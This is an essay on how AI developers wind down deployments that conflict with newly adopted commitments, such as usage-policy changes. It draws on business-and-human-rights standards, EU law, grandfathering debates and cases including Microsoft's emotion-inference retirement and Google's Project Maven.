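# How AI developers should wind down deployments that conflict with newly adopted commitments

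## When a new commitment conflicts with an existing deployment

A deployment is any arrangement that lets people outside an AI developer's staff use one of its models. It may be a consumer chatbot, an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers), a custom contract, a copy installed on a customer's machines, or a release of the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which anyone can then download and run). Developers routinely end deployments, often because a newer model is better or cheaper. But sometimes a developer adopts a commitment and finds that an existing deployment conflicts with it. The developer then has to decide whether to end the deployment, how fast, and what it owes the people using it.

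A commitment is a rule that a developer has publicly bound itself to follow. The most familiar kind is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the developer's models. Contracts usually incorporate this policy by reference, so editing it can change a customer's obligations without a new signature. Other commitments include safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and product policies, which define what the developer will offer.

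Most conflicts arise because commitments and deployments change on different schedules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revises its usage policy about once a year. It published one revision on 15 August 2025, effective 15 September (Anthropic, *Usage policy update*, 2025), and the next on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November (Anthropic, *2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). Customers had 31 days to adjust the first time and 35 the second. But a contract can run for years, and a hospital may need more than a month just to test a replacement.

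Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to sign contracts with some government customers that tailor its restrictions to their public mission and legal authority. If such a contract has its own list of permitted uses, a later change to the public policy may not apply to that customer. The developer has then made conflicting promises to the public and the customer, and it can't keep both by enforcing the policy.

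### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict arises when the developer has no objection to the customer or the model but now forbids something the customer does with it. Anthropic says its own prohibitions concern how people use its products and do not exclude any industry as such. A customer can resolve this kind of conflict by dropping the forbidden use and keeping the rest of the service, unless that use is the only reason it bought the service.

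In other cases the customer itself becomes ineligible. When Microsoft tightened its rules on facial recognition in June 2022, it required new customers to apply for access and gave existing customers one year to apply and win approval for their particular uses. Anyone without approval would lose access from 30 June 2023 (Microsoft, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). A customer whose ownership has changed may have no way to qualify. For example, OpenAI decided to end its contract with the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor, because it feared the new owner would break OpenAI's existing terms (OpenAI, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*).

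A model can also fall below a safety standard even when every customer behaves well. Suppose a developer decides that any model able to give serious help with dangerous biology needs a filter on its answers, but an older model with that ability is still in use without one. Customers can't fix this, but the developer often can, by adding the filter or moving customers to a model that has one. A conflict over safety standards therefore need not end in an exit.

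Finally, a developer may give up a whole type of product. In the same June 2022 announcement, Microsoft retired the functions of its face-analysis service that purported to infer emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It dropped emotion inference partly because researchers had no agreed definition of "emotions" and the link between expression and feeling did not hold reliably across regions and populations. It also worried about privacy, and about customers using these functions to stereotype people or deny them services. A customer's promise to use the functions responsibly would not solve the scientific problems. Even so, Microsoft kept the capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, including in Seeing AI, its app for people with impaired sight. When a developer allows exceptions like this, somebody has to decide who gets one.

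### Adopting a rule and enforcing one

Anthropic's October 2026 revision added a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that the ban is limited to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose, and that it exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing. The main means of enforcement, Claude's ability to end some persistently abusive conversations, had existed since August 2025. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders might also lose their accounts.

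The ban will disturb few deployments, but it shows how a conflict can arise in borderline cases. Anthropic's conversation-ending feature works in its own products, Claude.ai and Claude Code, but the policy also covers companies that build on the API and their users. For those companies, Anthropic has only its general sanctions, which are to warn a user or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. A game studio whose players torment a Claude-driven character for hours would have reason to ask whether the ban applies. The exemption for dark creative themes probably protects the studio, but Anthropic's announcement gives no precise threshold.

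Anthropic described most of the changes in the same revision as clarifications. For example, it gathered its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one new section, and explained that it had already prohibited this activity under several older headings. A year earlier, it had rewritten its language on law enforcement and said explicitly that the rewrite did not change what it allowed. Some changes loosened restrictions on customers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that political campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

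A customer caught by a new rule has a stronger claim against the developer than one that broke an existing rule. It has done nothing wrong. It built a product, trained staff and perhaps turned down a rival supplier, relying on terms that the developer wrote and then chose to change. A customer that runs a network of fake news sites after accepting a rule against them can ask for a fair hearing and proof, but it can hardly complain that the developer has upset a legitimate plan.

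A developer can reply that the customer agreed to a policy that could change. Anthropic, for example, tells users that it will update its policy as the technology and its risks evolve. The customer therefore had no right to assume the rules would stay the same, and a prudent buyer would have planned for some change. But agreeing that the policy could change doesn't mean that the customer accepted this particular change, or that a month is long enough to adapt to it.

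The hard cases lie between new rules and clarifications of old ones. A developer may leave a well-known breach of its policy alone for years, then issue a "clarification" that becomes the first real enforcement. Although the rule isn't new, the customer had good reason to read the developer's silence as permission, so its position looks much like that of a customer facing a new rule. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) made the related point to German product teams that even if a revision only writes down existing practice, a company's clients or its own lawyers can now hold the explicit wording against it. A developer that calls a change a clarification should therefore check how it has treated customers before assuming that it owes them nothing extra.

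### The means of exit

A developer can end a deployment without switching it off. The mildest step is to refuse new customers, as Microsoft did with emotion inference on 21 June 2022. A developer can also withhold future models, as OpenAI did with Cursor, so that the customer keeps what it has while its competitors get better models. It can let a contract run out without renewing it, as Google did with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Or it can remove only the offending capability. Microsoft left basic face detection, such as finding a face in a picture or checking whether it is blurred, open to everyone without requiring them to apply.

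The remaining steps stop the service itself. In a phase-out, the developer sets a final date and gives existing customers until then to leave. Microsoft, for example, gave users of emotion inference a little over a year, until 30 June 2023. In a suspension, the developer stops the service immediately but may restore it later, whereas a shutoff ends access permanently.

This order of severity is rough. A suspension is more disruptive at first because nobody has had time to prepare, but it may last only a week, while a phase-out is permanent and so takes more away in the long run. Developers also combine the steps. Under one announcement, Microsoft refused new customers, phased out access for existing ones and kept an exception for accessibility.

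How far each step works depends on who holds the model.

| Means of exit | Hosted API | Model on a customer's machines | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new customers | Effective: the developer opens no new accounts | Effective: the developer grants no new licences | Weak: the developer can take down its own download page, but copies still circulate |
| Withhold future models | Effective | Effective, though the old model keeps working | Effective for later releases only |
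| Decline to renew | Access ends with the contract | The right to use the model ends; the software may run on | Usually no contract term to run out |
| Restrict features | The developer changes its own servers | The customer must install an update | The developer can change later versions and their licence |
| Phase out | The developer sets a date and can lower usage limits on the way | The developer can taper support and updates | The developer can only stop supporting the model |
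| Suspend | Immediate and reversible | Possible only if the software depends on a remote check | Impossible |
| Shut off | Immediate | Needs a remote lock or the customer's cooperation | Impossible |

With a hosted API, the developer runs the model, so it can carry out every step of a wind-down alone. It can usually also see some of what customers do. Anthropic, for example, has a Safeguards Team that runs detection and monitoring. The same is true of consumer products and mostly true of models sold through cloud companies and resellers, although the reseller may know the final customer better than the developer does.

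When a model runs on a customer's own machines, the developer has legal rights but less practical control. It can end the licence, which makes continued use a breach of contract, and stop providing updates and technical help. The model will still run unless the developer built in an expiring licence key or an online check. If the machines are cut off from the internet, the developer may not know whether the customer has stopped using the model. The developer has to negotiate these controls before installation, because a customer has little reason to grant them once a dispute has begun.

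A developer cannot recall open weights once it has released them, so a new commitment mainly affects what it does next. The developer can publish a warning, withdraw its own copy and attach stricter terms to the next version. But people who already have the files can keep running them, and those with some technical skill can also remove the safeguards.

A developer may be able to shut off a model without being able to do so safely. Anthropic requires customers who let Claude control potentially dangerous equipment without human approval to ensure that the equipment stops or holds a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. A customer who has met this requirement is prepared for at least the first few minutes of a sudden shutdown. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations. This helps less directly, by ensuring that someone on the spot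 is trained to judge the case, but that person may not be able to handle the whole workload without the model.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer changes its usage policy to ban inferring emotions from faces and voices, because it now shares Microsoft's doubts about the science and thinks the technology is too easy to abuse. The published ban has no exceptions, and three existing deployments conflict with it.

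A call-centre company has fourteen months left on a two-year contract for API access. Its software scores callers and staff for anger and stress, and managers consult the scores when they assess staff. A hospital uses the API for a tool that detects distress in patients who cannot speak and alerts a nurse. An interior ministry runs the model on its own servers, with no connection to the developer, and its officers use it on recordings of interviews.

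All three uses are lawful where they take place, and all three customers have kept to their contracts, so the developer cannot accuse any of them of breaking an existing rule. Its choices depend on how the new rule is worded. Anthropic's ban on emotion recognition, for example, exempts uses for medical and safety reasons, which would very likely cover the hospital tool. The hypothetical developer has not yet decided whether to include an exemption.

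The developer could cut off the hospital this afternoon, but patients who have no other way to signal pain might suffer. It could cut off the call-centre company just as easily, though this would break a contract and cause some disruption. It cannot cut off the ministry, whose use of the model may do the most harm to the people on the other side of the table, because the ministry has its own copy and can keep using it whatever the developer announces.

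Companies that have left customers or countries over human rights have faced versions of this problem, and four arguments from those cases bear on what the developer should do. The argument from grandfathering is that customers who made arrangements in good faith under the old rules should be exempt from the new one, permanently or until a set date. The argument from notice is that the developer should warn people well before a service ends, because they need time to replace something they have planned around. The argument from harm to dependents is that leaving can injure people who rely on the service and had no say in the decision, so the developer must prevent or reduce that injury and may have to stay longer to do it. The argument from leverage is that a developer can sometimes change a customer's conduct while still doing business with them, so it should try that before it leaves.

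## What responsible disengagement means in business and human rights

Clothing brands, banks and oil companies were deciding whether to leave harmful business partners long before anyone sold access to an AI model. The main standard for such decisions is the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It applies to every company, whatever its size or industry, in every country, including those whose laws require less. The rights it covers include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two treaties that turned it into law, along with the International Labour Organization's basic labour rights.

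A company meets the standard mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for business-related harm to people. It should assess these harms before any major decision, and the United Nations gives a policy change as one example. An AI developer should therefore find out who would lose a service under a new usage policy before publishing it.

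### Causing, contributing and being linked

A company's obligations depend on how it is involved in a harm. If it causes the harm, by action or inaction, it must stop. If it contributes to harm done by someone else, it must stop contributing and use its leverage (its ability to change the other party's conduct) to reduce any remaining harm.

A company can also be directly linked to a harm it did not cause or contribute to, if a business partner does the harm in connection with the company's products or services. The company should try to prevent or reduce the harm. How far it should go depends on its leverage over the partner, how much it needs the relationship, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. It owes remedy only for harm it caused or contributed to.

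The hypothetical developer that has just banned emotion inference causes harm if its own chatbot wrongly assures a suicidal user that she sounds fine. It has probably contributed to harm if it sold the call-centre company a stress score that it knew to be unreliable, and managers marked staff down because of it. If the interior ministry bought a general-purpose model and used it on interviewees without telling the developer, the developer is probably only linked to any resulting harm. That last judgement would change if the developer's engineers had tuned the model for interviews, or had kept sending updates after they learned how officers used it.

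Ending a service is also an action, so if the developer shuts off the hospital's tool and nobody notices a patient in pain, it has contributed to that harm, however innocent its earlier role was. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible Disengagement*, guidance from an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, holds companies accountable for harm caused by their leaving as well as for harm they contributed to earlier. A developer that was only linked to a customer's misconduct can therefore bear more responsibility if it leaves badly than it did while it stayed.

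### When leaving is a last resort

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that lacks the leverage to stop an abuse, and can't gain more, should consider ending the business relationship. It should first get a credible assessment of the harm that ending it would do.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is more specific in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. It says leaving can be justified if attempts to reduce the harm have failed, if the company can't feasibly reduce it, or if the harm is too severe. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, compared the two standards in *Should I stay or should I go?* (2016) and noted that the OECD calls disengagement a "last resort", whereas the United Nations does not use that phrase.

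Companies have good reasons to try other measures before disengaging. A buyer that leaves a factory loses its influence there, and the abuse may continue while the factory supplies other buyers. Workers may lose their jobs. If the departing company sells its stake, the new owner may care less about human rights, as critics feared when the Norwegian phone company Telenor sold its business in Myanmar.

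A company can treat disengagement as a last resort and still leave before trying anything else if the harm is severe enough, because any one of the OECD's three situations can justify leaving. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. SOMO found that neither standard settles whether a company must ever leave immediately. It thinks a company should seriously consider doing so when it faces a broad range of gross violations, and that immediate exit may be right when a partner has deliberately and irreparably violated someone's rights.

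"Not feasible" is harder to define. SOMO suggested that reducing the harm is not feasible when the company has run out of realistic ways to gain influence, or when the partner caused the harm deliberately or ignored preventive measures. A lack of information can also make it infeasible. The Ethical Trading Initiative cites companies that publicly decided to leave China's Xinjiang region because they could not get credible information about their links to Uyghur forced labour. The invented developer has a similar problem getting information from the interior ministry's disconnected servers.

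Companies can also abuse the idea that leaving is a last resort by trying to fix the problem indefinitely. SOMO's interviewees recommended a plan with measurable targets and a deadline, and leaving if the partner misses them. One warned against using unrealistic plans to delay leaving.

### Risk to people and risk to the company

*Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), addresses the most difficult settings. According to the Ethical Trading Initiative's summary, these include armed conflict, political turmoil and systematic abuse by the state. They also include places where local law protects people poorly or requires companies to restrict privacy or free expression. A company there may face charges of complicity if a state agency uses the company's products to violate rights.

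OHCHR's main addition is the distinction between risk to people and risk to the company. Managers usually begin with legal, commercial and reputational risks, and reducing these sometimes protects people too. But a company that leaves under public pressure may improve its reputation without helping the people who remain.

Suppose the developer announces that it has ended its contract with the interior ministry. Its staff are relieved and the press coverage is favourable, while the ministry's officers keep using the copy they already have. The exit may still be right, because the developer will stop profiting from the interviews and stop improving the tool. But it has done little for the people being interviewed, and the developer should not claim otherwise.

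B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving*, a report on how multinationals can leave Russia, cites OHCHR's view that paying taxes to a government does not by itself involve a company in that government's abuses. By the same reasoning, selling chatbot subscriptions to the public in a repressive country does not by itself involve a developer in abuses by that country's police, though a developer that supplies the police is much closer to the harm.

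### How a buyer leaves responsibly

The Ethical Trading Initiative uses "responsible disengagement" to mean withdrawing, wholly or partly, in a way that identifies, prevents and reduces harm to people's rights. A sharp cut in orders counts as disengagement because it can hurt workers as much as a full exit. The AI equivalent would be a usage limit so low that the customer can no longer run its product.

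The guidance has ten principles. The most basic is that a company must respect human rights whatever its reason for leaving, including a commercial one, and that no contract clause removes this responsibility. The company should consult the people affected, continue its due diligence throughout, assess the risks to people before it decides, and try to improve the relationship before ending it. It should treat leaving as a process that takes time, and remedy any harm to which it contributes. Buyers should also watch for several of them leaving at once, avoid moving orders to places with weaker labour protection, and make sure that workers do not bear an unfair share of the costs of climate policy.

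The process has four stages, and each has a plausible equivalent for an AI developer.

| Stage | What the Ethical Trading Initiative asks of a buyer | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Early preparation | Write an exit policy, learn who depends on the relationship, and put exit terms in contracts | Record which customers serve patients, children or others who could come to harm, and agree on exit terms before installing a model |
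| Decision | Assess the risks, hear the supplier, and consult workers where they could suffer | Check a proposed rule against existing deployments, and hear the customers it would catch |
| Execution | Reduce orders on a written timetable, support the supplier, and confirm that it has told its workers | Reduce access on a written timetable, help customers move, and confirm that they have told their own users |
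| Afterwards | Monitor the effects, typically for about six months, and keep complaint channels open | Monitor the effects, and take complaints from users as well as from the account holder |

Companies often handle the decision to leave badly because they don't involve the right people. The Ethical Trading Initiative found that managers or commercial teams often make the decision and bring in human rights staff only during or after the exit, when the damage may already have happened. Some companies have responded by setting up committees of buyers and human rights staff. An AI developer could make the opposite mistake if its policy team wrote a rule for good ethical reasons without asking the sales engineers, who know that a hospital relies on what the rule forbids.

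The guidance also reproduces a model contract clause from the Responsible Contracting Project. The clause requires whichever party ends the agreement, whatever the reason, to consider the harm to people, work with the other party to reduce it and give reasonable notice. The project wrote it for supply contracts, but because the duties apply to whichever party is leaving, a developer could use the clause almost word for word in an API contract.

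### What EU law requires

The European Union tried to turn part of this into law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in force since July 2024, originally required large companies to suspend a harmful relationship and, as a last resort, end it. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the directive as part of its omnibus package. The Council adopted the changes on 24 February 2026 (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I*, 2026), and they took effect on 18 March (DLA Piper, *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force*, 2026).

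The final text from the Council of the EU drops the duty to end business relationships but keeps a duty to suspend them when a company's other measures have failed to prevent or stop a harm. The company must then refuse to start new business with the partner or extend existing business. It must also suspend the activities concerned if the law governing the contract allows it, and adopt a stronger plan to deal with the harm if it can reasonably expect the plan to work. While that expectation remains reasonable, regulators can't penalise the company merely for continuing the relationship.

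Before suspending, the company must compare the harm from suspension with the harm it has failed to stop. It may carry on only if it can reasonably expect the harm from suspension to be "manifestly more severe", and it must be ready to justify that decision to its regulator. If it suspends, it must give the partner reasonable notice, act to limit the resulting harm and keep the decision under review. If it carries on, it must monitor the harm it has failed to stop and periodically reconsider.

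Companies will still end contracts. *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, criticized the directive for no longer setting requirements for doing this responsibly, which leaves companies to rely on the UN and OECD standards. The amendments also removed the duty to consult affected people about a suspension. ClientEarth argued that a company can hardly monitor the effects without talking to those people. National governments may set stricter rules on suspension and exit when they write the directive into their own law, which they must do by July 2028. Companies must comply from July 2029.

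The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It also covers foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU, regardless of how many people they employ, so a large American AI developer could fall under it.

Even so, the directive probably would not oblige that developer to suspend a customer. It applies to a company's "chain of activities", which the 2024 text defined to include suppliers but, on the customer side, only partners who distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf. The 2026 amendments did not change that definition. A developer might have to suspend a contractor that mistreats the people who label its training data, but the directive does not appear to cover a ministry that misuses its model.

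A developer could still adopt the directive's test voluntarily. The hospital would probably pass it, because withdrawing the service from patients who can't otherwise signal pain looks much worse than occasionally giving a nurse a false alarm. The call-centre company would lose only a management tool, so the developer should suspend that service if it can't fix the scoring.

### From suppliers to customers

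The Guiding Principles themselves cover customers, since they extend to harm linked to a company's products and services. The United Nations mentions clients as well as suppliers when explaining where companies should look for risk. When the EU was negotiating its directive, OHCHR objected to any loophole that would let companies ignore severe harm because it happens when others use their products. It said companies can always take reasonable steps to reduce such risks, and it pointed to examples in a September 2022 note from its B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies.

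The three forms of involvement, the duty to assess harm before deciding, and the concern for people over reputation all apply to AI developers unchanged. The practical advice on exit needs adapting, because most of it assumes that a buyer is leaving a supplier.

When a buyer stops ordering from a factory, the factory loses revenue but keeps its machines, and if its fire doors were locked before, they probably stay locked. A developer that cuts off a hosted model removes the tool itself, so the customer can't use it to hurt anyone, though it may find another. Leaving can therefore stop a harm directly, which weakens the case for treating it as a last resort. This doesn't apply when the customer has its own copy of the model, and the developer may then lose what influence it had by leaving.

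A developer is also more likely than a buyer to be contributing to the harm. Merely supplying a general tool, such as a spreadsheet program that someone uses for fraud, doesn't count as contributing. But a developer that sells a tool designed for the harmful use, or keeps serving a customer it knows to be abusing people, must stop contributing, and urging the customer to behave better isn't enough. It may be able to stop without dropping the customer. For example, it could switch off the call-centre company's stress scores but keep providing automatic transcripts.

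The United Nations calls a business relationship "crucial" when it supplies something essential to the company considering leaving and no reasonable alternative exists. An AI developer usually gets only money from a customer, but the customer may be unable to work without the developer. Just as a buyer planning to leave a factory should consider what share of the factory's output it buys, a developer should consider how much of the customer's work depends on the model and what would happen to people before the customer could replace it.

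The warning about simultaneous exits applies well to AI developers. If several leading developers banned emotion inference in the same month, each might wrongly assume that the hospital could switch to a competitor. They could avoid this by comparing timetables or agreeing to exempt medical uses, though they would need legal advice before coordinating on which customers to serve.

Consultation is harder for a developer. The people affected by an API may be its customers' customers, whose names the developer may not know, whereas a factory's workers are in one place and may have a union. The developer can ask its customer to contact them, but the customer might not pass on the news. Trade unions report that suppliers sometimes delay telling workers about an exit for fear that they will leave, and a software company might hide bad news from its users for the same reason. Where direct consultation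 is impossible, the United Nations recommends consulting credible independent experts. For the hospital's tool, these could include patient groups and nurses who work with people who can't speak.

### Commitments that are not about rights

AI commitments on catastrophic risk fit the business and human rights framework, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life. The harm would be grave, widespread and irreversible, and the United Nations tells companies to deal first with harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreparable. Due diligence also covers harm that has not yet happened.

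Other parts of the standard fit less well. Nobody can consult the victims of an attack that may never occur, and estimates of its likelihood are very uncertain. Leverage over customers doesn't help when the fault lies in the model. The OECD's tests are still useful. A working filter would make it feasible to reduce the harm without withdrawing. If the developer can't build one, the severity of the harm may justify a fast exit that would be unreasonable in an ordinary dispute.

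Some commitments, such as Anthropic's rule against needless cruelty to its models, are based on a company's own values and do not protect a recognised human right. A company is free to adopt such a rule, but it can't cite the severity of a human rights abuse to excuse a hasty exit. The closest precedent in the Ethical Trading Initiative's guidance is a grocery retailer that moved towards premium, sustainable canned goods and dropped a supplier that couldn't show it met the new requirements. The supplier had not failed to deliver or broken its contract. The guidance classes this as a commercial decision, and the buyer still has to look after the people the exit would harm.

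Emotion inference falls between the two. Doubts about the science alone might not amount to a human rights concern, but using an unreliable test to judge workers or suspects affects their rights to privacy and equal treatment. A developer should therefore write down which harms its new rule is meant to prevent, since those harms affect how quickly the developer can justify leaving.

### Standards without much force

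These standards are mostly voluntary, apart from the EU directive and any requirements in national law. The United Nations treats the responsibility to respect human rights as separate from legal liability. People can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that governments run under the OECD Guidelines, but it is not a court. A developer can bind itself more firmly by putting exit duties into its contracts.

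A contract can also make it hard to leave. The EU directive requires suspension only where the governing law permits it. The Ethical Trading Initiative is stricter and says that laws restricting exit do not justify staying in a relationship involved in severe abuse. A developer with fourteen months left on a contract and no right to suspend it may have to choose between breaching it and continuing to take part in the harm.

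Human rights standards protect people, and most AI customers affected by a new commitment are organisations. If the call-centre company loses the money it spent building its software, that isn't a human rights harm, although its staff may have a claim to protection if they lose their jobs. The Ethical Trading Initiative wants suppliers to have time to find other buyers, but chiefly for the sake of their workers. Human rights standards don't determine whether a customer that kept to the old rules has earned the right to continue under them, which is a question of fairness between the developer and the customer.

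## Whether existing customers should be exempt from a new rule

Exempting existing arrangements from a new rule is called "grandfathering", after laws that several Southern US states passed around 1900. The laws imposed literacy tests on voters but excused men whose ancestors had been able to vote before Black Americans could, which exempted most white men. The Supreme Court struck down these exemptions in 1915. Modern grandfathering is usually less sinister, but it still makes what people may do depend on what was true before a certain date.

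A developer can let a customer keep a forbidden feature for a while without exempting it permanently. It can set a sunset date, when a temporary exemption ends for everyone who has it. It can grant a waiver after reviewing a particular case, and a new customer with the same needs could get one too. Or it can let the customer's contract run out, though the time allowed then depends on when the customer signed rather than on a decision about how much time it deserves. If the contract renews automatically, the customer may get an unintended permanent exemption.

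### The argument for an exemption

The argument for grandfathering has four premises:

1. The customer relied on the old terms and will lose something it can't get back if they change.
2. The developer invited that reliance by selling the service on those terms.
3. A developer should keep its promises to customers.
4. It is unfair to change the rules after people have committed themselves under them.

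If all of these conditions hold, the developer should let the customer continue under the old rules, at least until the customer has received what it paid for.

How far a customer relied on the old terms is a question of fact. The call-centre company in the invented case built software around the stress scores and trained managers to read them. The company will lose some of that investment, but the parts of the software that record and transcribe calls will still work. The developer should count only what the company can't recover, which may be much less than it spent.

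It is harder to settle whether the developer invited the reliance. The philosopher Alexander Brown argued in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations for Public Administration* (2017) that an expectation is legitimate when the authority is responsible for creating it. English judges reasoned similarly in the 1999 *Coughlan* case. A health authority had persuaded a severely disabled woman to move into a new care home by promising that she could live there for life, and later decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal stopped the closure. It gave weight to how few people had received the promise, how much it mattered to them, and that keeping it would cost the authority only money.

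That doctrine binds public bodies, not companies, but it helps show which customers have stronger claims to an exemption. If a salesperson told the call-centre company that emotion scoring would be available for the full two years, the developer is in much the same position as the health authority. The company has a weaker claim if it only clicked through standard terms, especially if the developer has described its policy as a "living document", as Anthropic does.

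Promises matter because other people plan around them. T. M. Scanlon built his account of promising on this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). But a promise to one person doesn't cancel obligations to others. The call centre's staff had no part in the contract, so the developer can't answer their complaint about unreliable scores by pointing to what it promised their employer. The developer can often make up for a broken promise to a customer with a refund.

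The complaint about changing rules midway draws on the case against retroactive laws, which penalise people for conduct that was allowed at the time. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists such laws among the ways a legal system can fail. Most new usage rules are not retroactive. A ban on emotion inference that starts next March doesn't penalise customers for inferring emotions last year, although it would if the developer closed their accounts for having done so. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court likewise held that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on earlier law. Fuller thought that if everyone who had relied on a law were safe from any change to it, the law could never change.

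### The argument against

The main objection to exempting existing customers is that the exemption would allow the harm that motivated the rule to continue. Suppose the developer bans emotion inference because the scores are unreliable and people suffer when managers act on them. A wrong score hurts a worker just as much if the employer became a customer before the ban, though that timing may affect what the developer owes the employer.

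Exemptions also change how customers behave. Louis Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), compared a change in the law to any other business risk, such as a fall in demand. Companies that expect the government to shield them from new rules have too little reason to avoid activities that it is likely to ban. If a developer always exempts existing customers, a customer with a dubious product has a reason to sign the longest contract it can get. If the developer also announces a rule a month before it starts, it encourages customers to rush to sign before then. Those customers can then sell products that later competitors can't build with the developer's AI.

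The US Clean Air Act of 1970, a well-known example from environmental law, set strict standards for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones unless their owners modified them. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close eventually. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz argued in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007) that the exemption instead gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running, because a replacement would have to meet the new standards.

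Climate policy raised the same issue when governments began to limit carbon emissions. In the first years of the EU's emissions trading system, governments gave companies most of their permits free, largely in proportion to past emissions, so the biggest polluters got the most. Only a few philosophers have defended this. Luc Bovens, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), argued that people who started using a shared resource when it seemed plentiful, and invested on that basis, keep some claim to it once it becomes scarce. Carl Knight, in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014), argued more modestly that heavy emitters usually lose more by cutting to a given level, and that most theories of justice give some weight to such losses. Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha, in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (2011), thought that people's expectation of continuing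 to emit could limit how a society may respond to climate change, even though their emissions were above a fair share.

Knight's point applies to AI customers too. A stress score does the same harm whenever the customer signed up, but stopping costs an existing customer more because it has a system to dismantle. A developer can therefore consistently turn away a new customer today and give an old one some time. I don't think the cost of moving can justify more than that, though, because the developer has other ways to deal with it, such as refunding fees or lending engineers to help build a replacement. A permanent exemption spares the customer that cost by letting the harm to the people being scored continue.

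There is also a practical argument for exemptions. A developer that had to drop every non-conforming customer on the day it adopted a rule would probably adopt fewer rules, or write them more loosely. Exempting three old customers could be reasonable if the rule keeps out three hundred new ones. But developers have an obvious interest in exaggerating this difficulty, and setting an end date for the exemption usually resolves it.

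### Google lets a contract run out

Google signed a contract in September 2017 to work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The contract lasted 18 months, according to The Intercept (2018). Google told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2019) reported that leaked documents showed executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. After journalists revealed the work in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

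Six days later, Google published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In a post the same day, Google rejected calls to cancel the Maven contract, writing that its cloud business "honors its contracts". It described the work as low-resolution object identification whose overarching aim was to save lives, so it wasn't conceding that Maven was a weapons project.

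Google continued working on Maven for about nine months after adopting its principles, although many of its employees thought the principles forbade the work. This avoided a breach of contract and gave the Pentagon time to find another contractor. The compromise was tolerable largely because so little of the contract was left. If Google had signed a ten-year contract, honouring it would have meant exempting Maven from the principles for most of a decade.

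The exit also did less than the protesters wanted, because Google kept renting computers to Maven after it stopped contributing its specialist skill. In March 2019, The Intercept obtained an email in which Google's Kent Walker told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. It fitted the principles, under which Google would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something custom.

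The principles may have cost Google more in new business. In October 2018 it stopped bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unsure the work would fit its principles and also disliked the plan to award the whole contract to one supplier. Because Google had both reasons, it is unclear how much of the lost business was due to the principles.

### When a developer drops its commitment

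On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition to lead it, and that democracies should win. Google said it would now judge case by case whether benefits substantially outweighed risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

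Five months later, Google signed a new Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did three other AI companies (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). In April 2026, Google amended its contract to allow classified work (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, then named Google as one of eight companies supplying its classified networks.

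The new agreement with the Pentagon says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to experts interviewed in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. Google has kept some restraint, withdrawing in February 2026 from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

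Google's reversal weakens the case for disruptive exits. Suppose a use does harm *h* each year, and ending it causes customers and dependents a one-time loss *C* at the start, however long the rule lasts. Suppose also that the use resumes as soon as the developer drops its rule. If the rule lasts *D* years, the exit prevents harm of *h × D*, so it is worth the disruption only if *h × D* is greater than *C*. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. If a developer has a one-in-four chance of abandoning its rule each year, the rule will last about four years on average.

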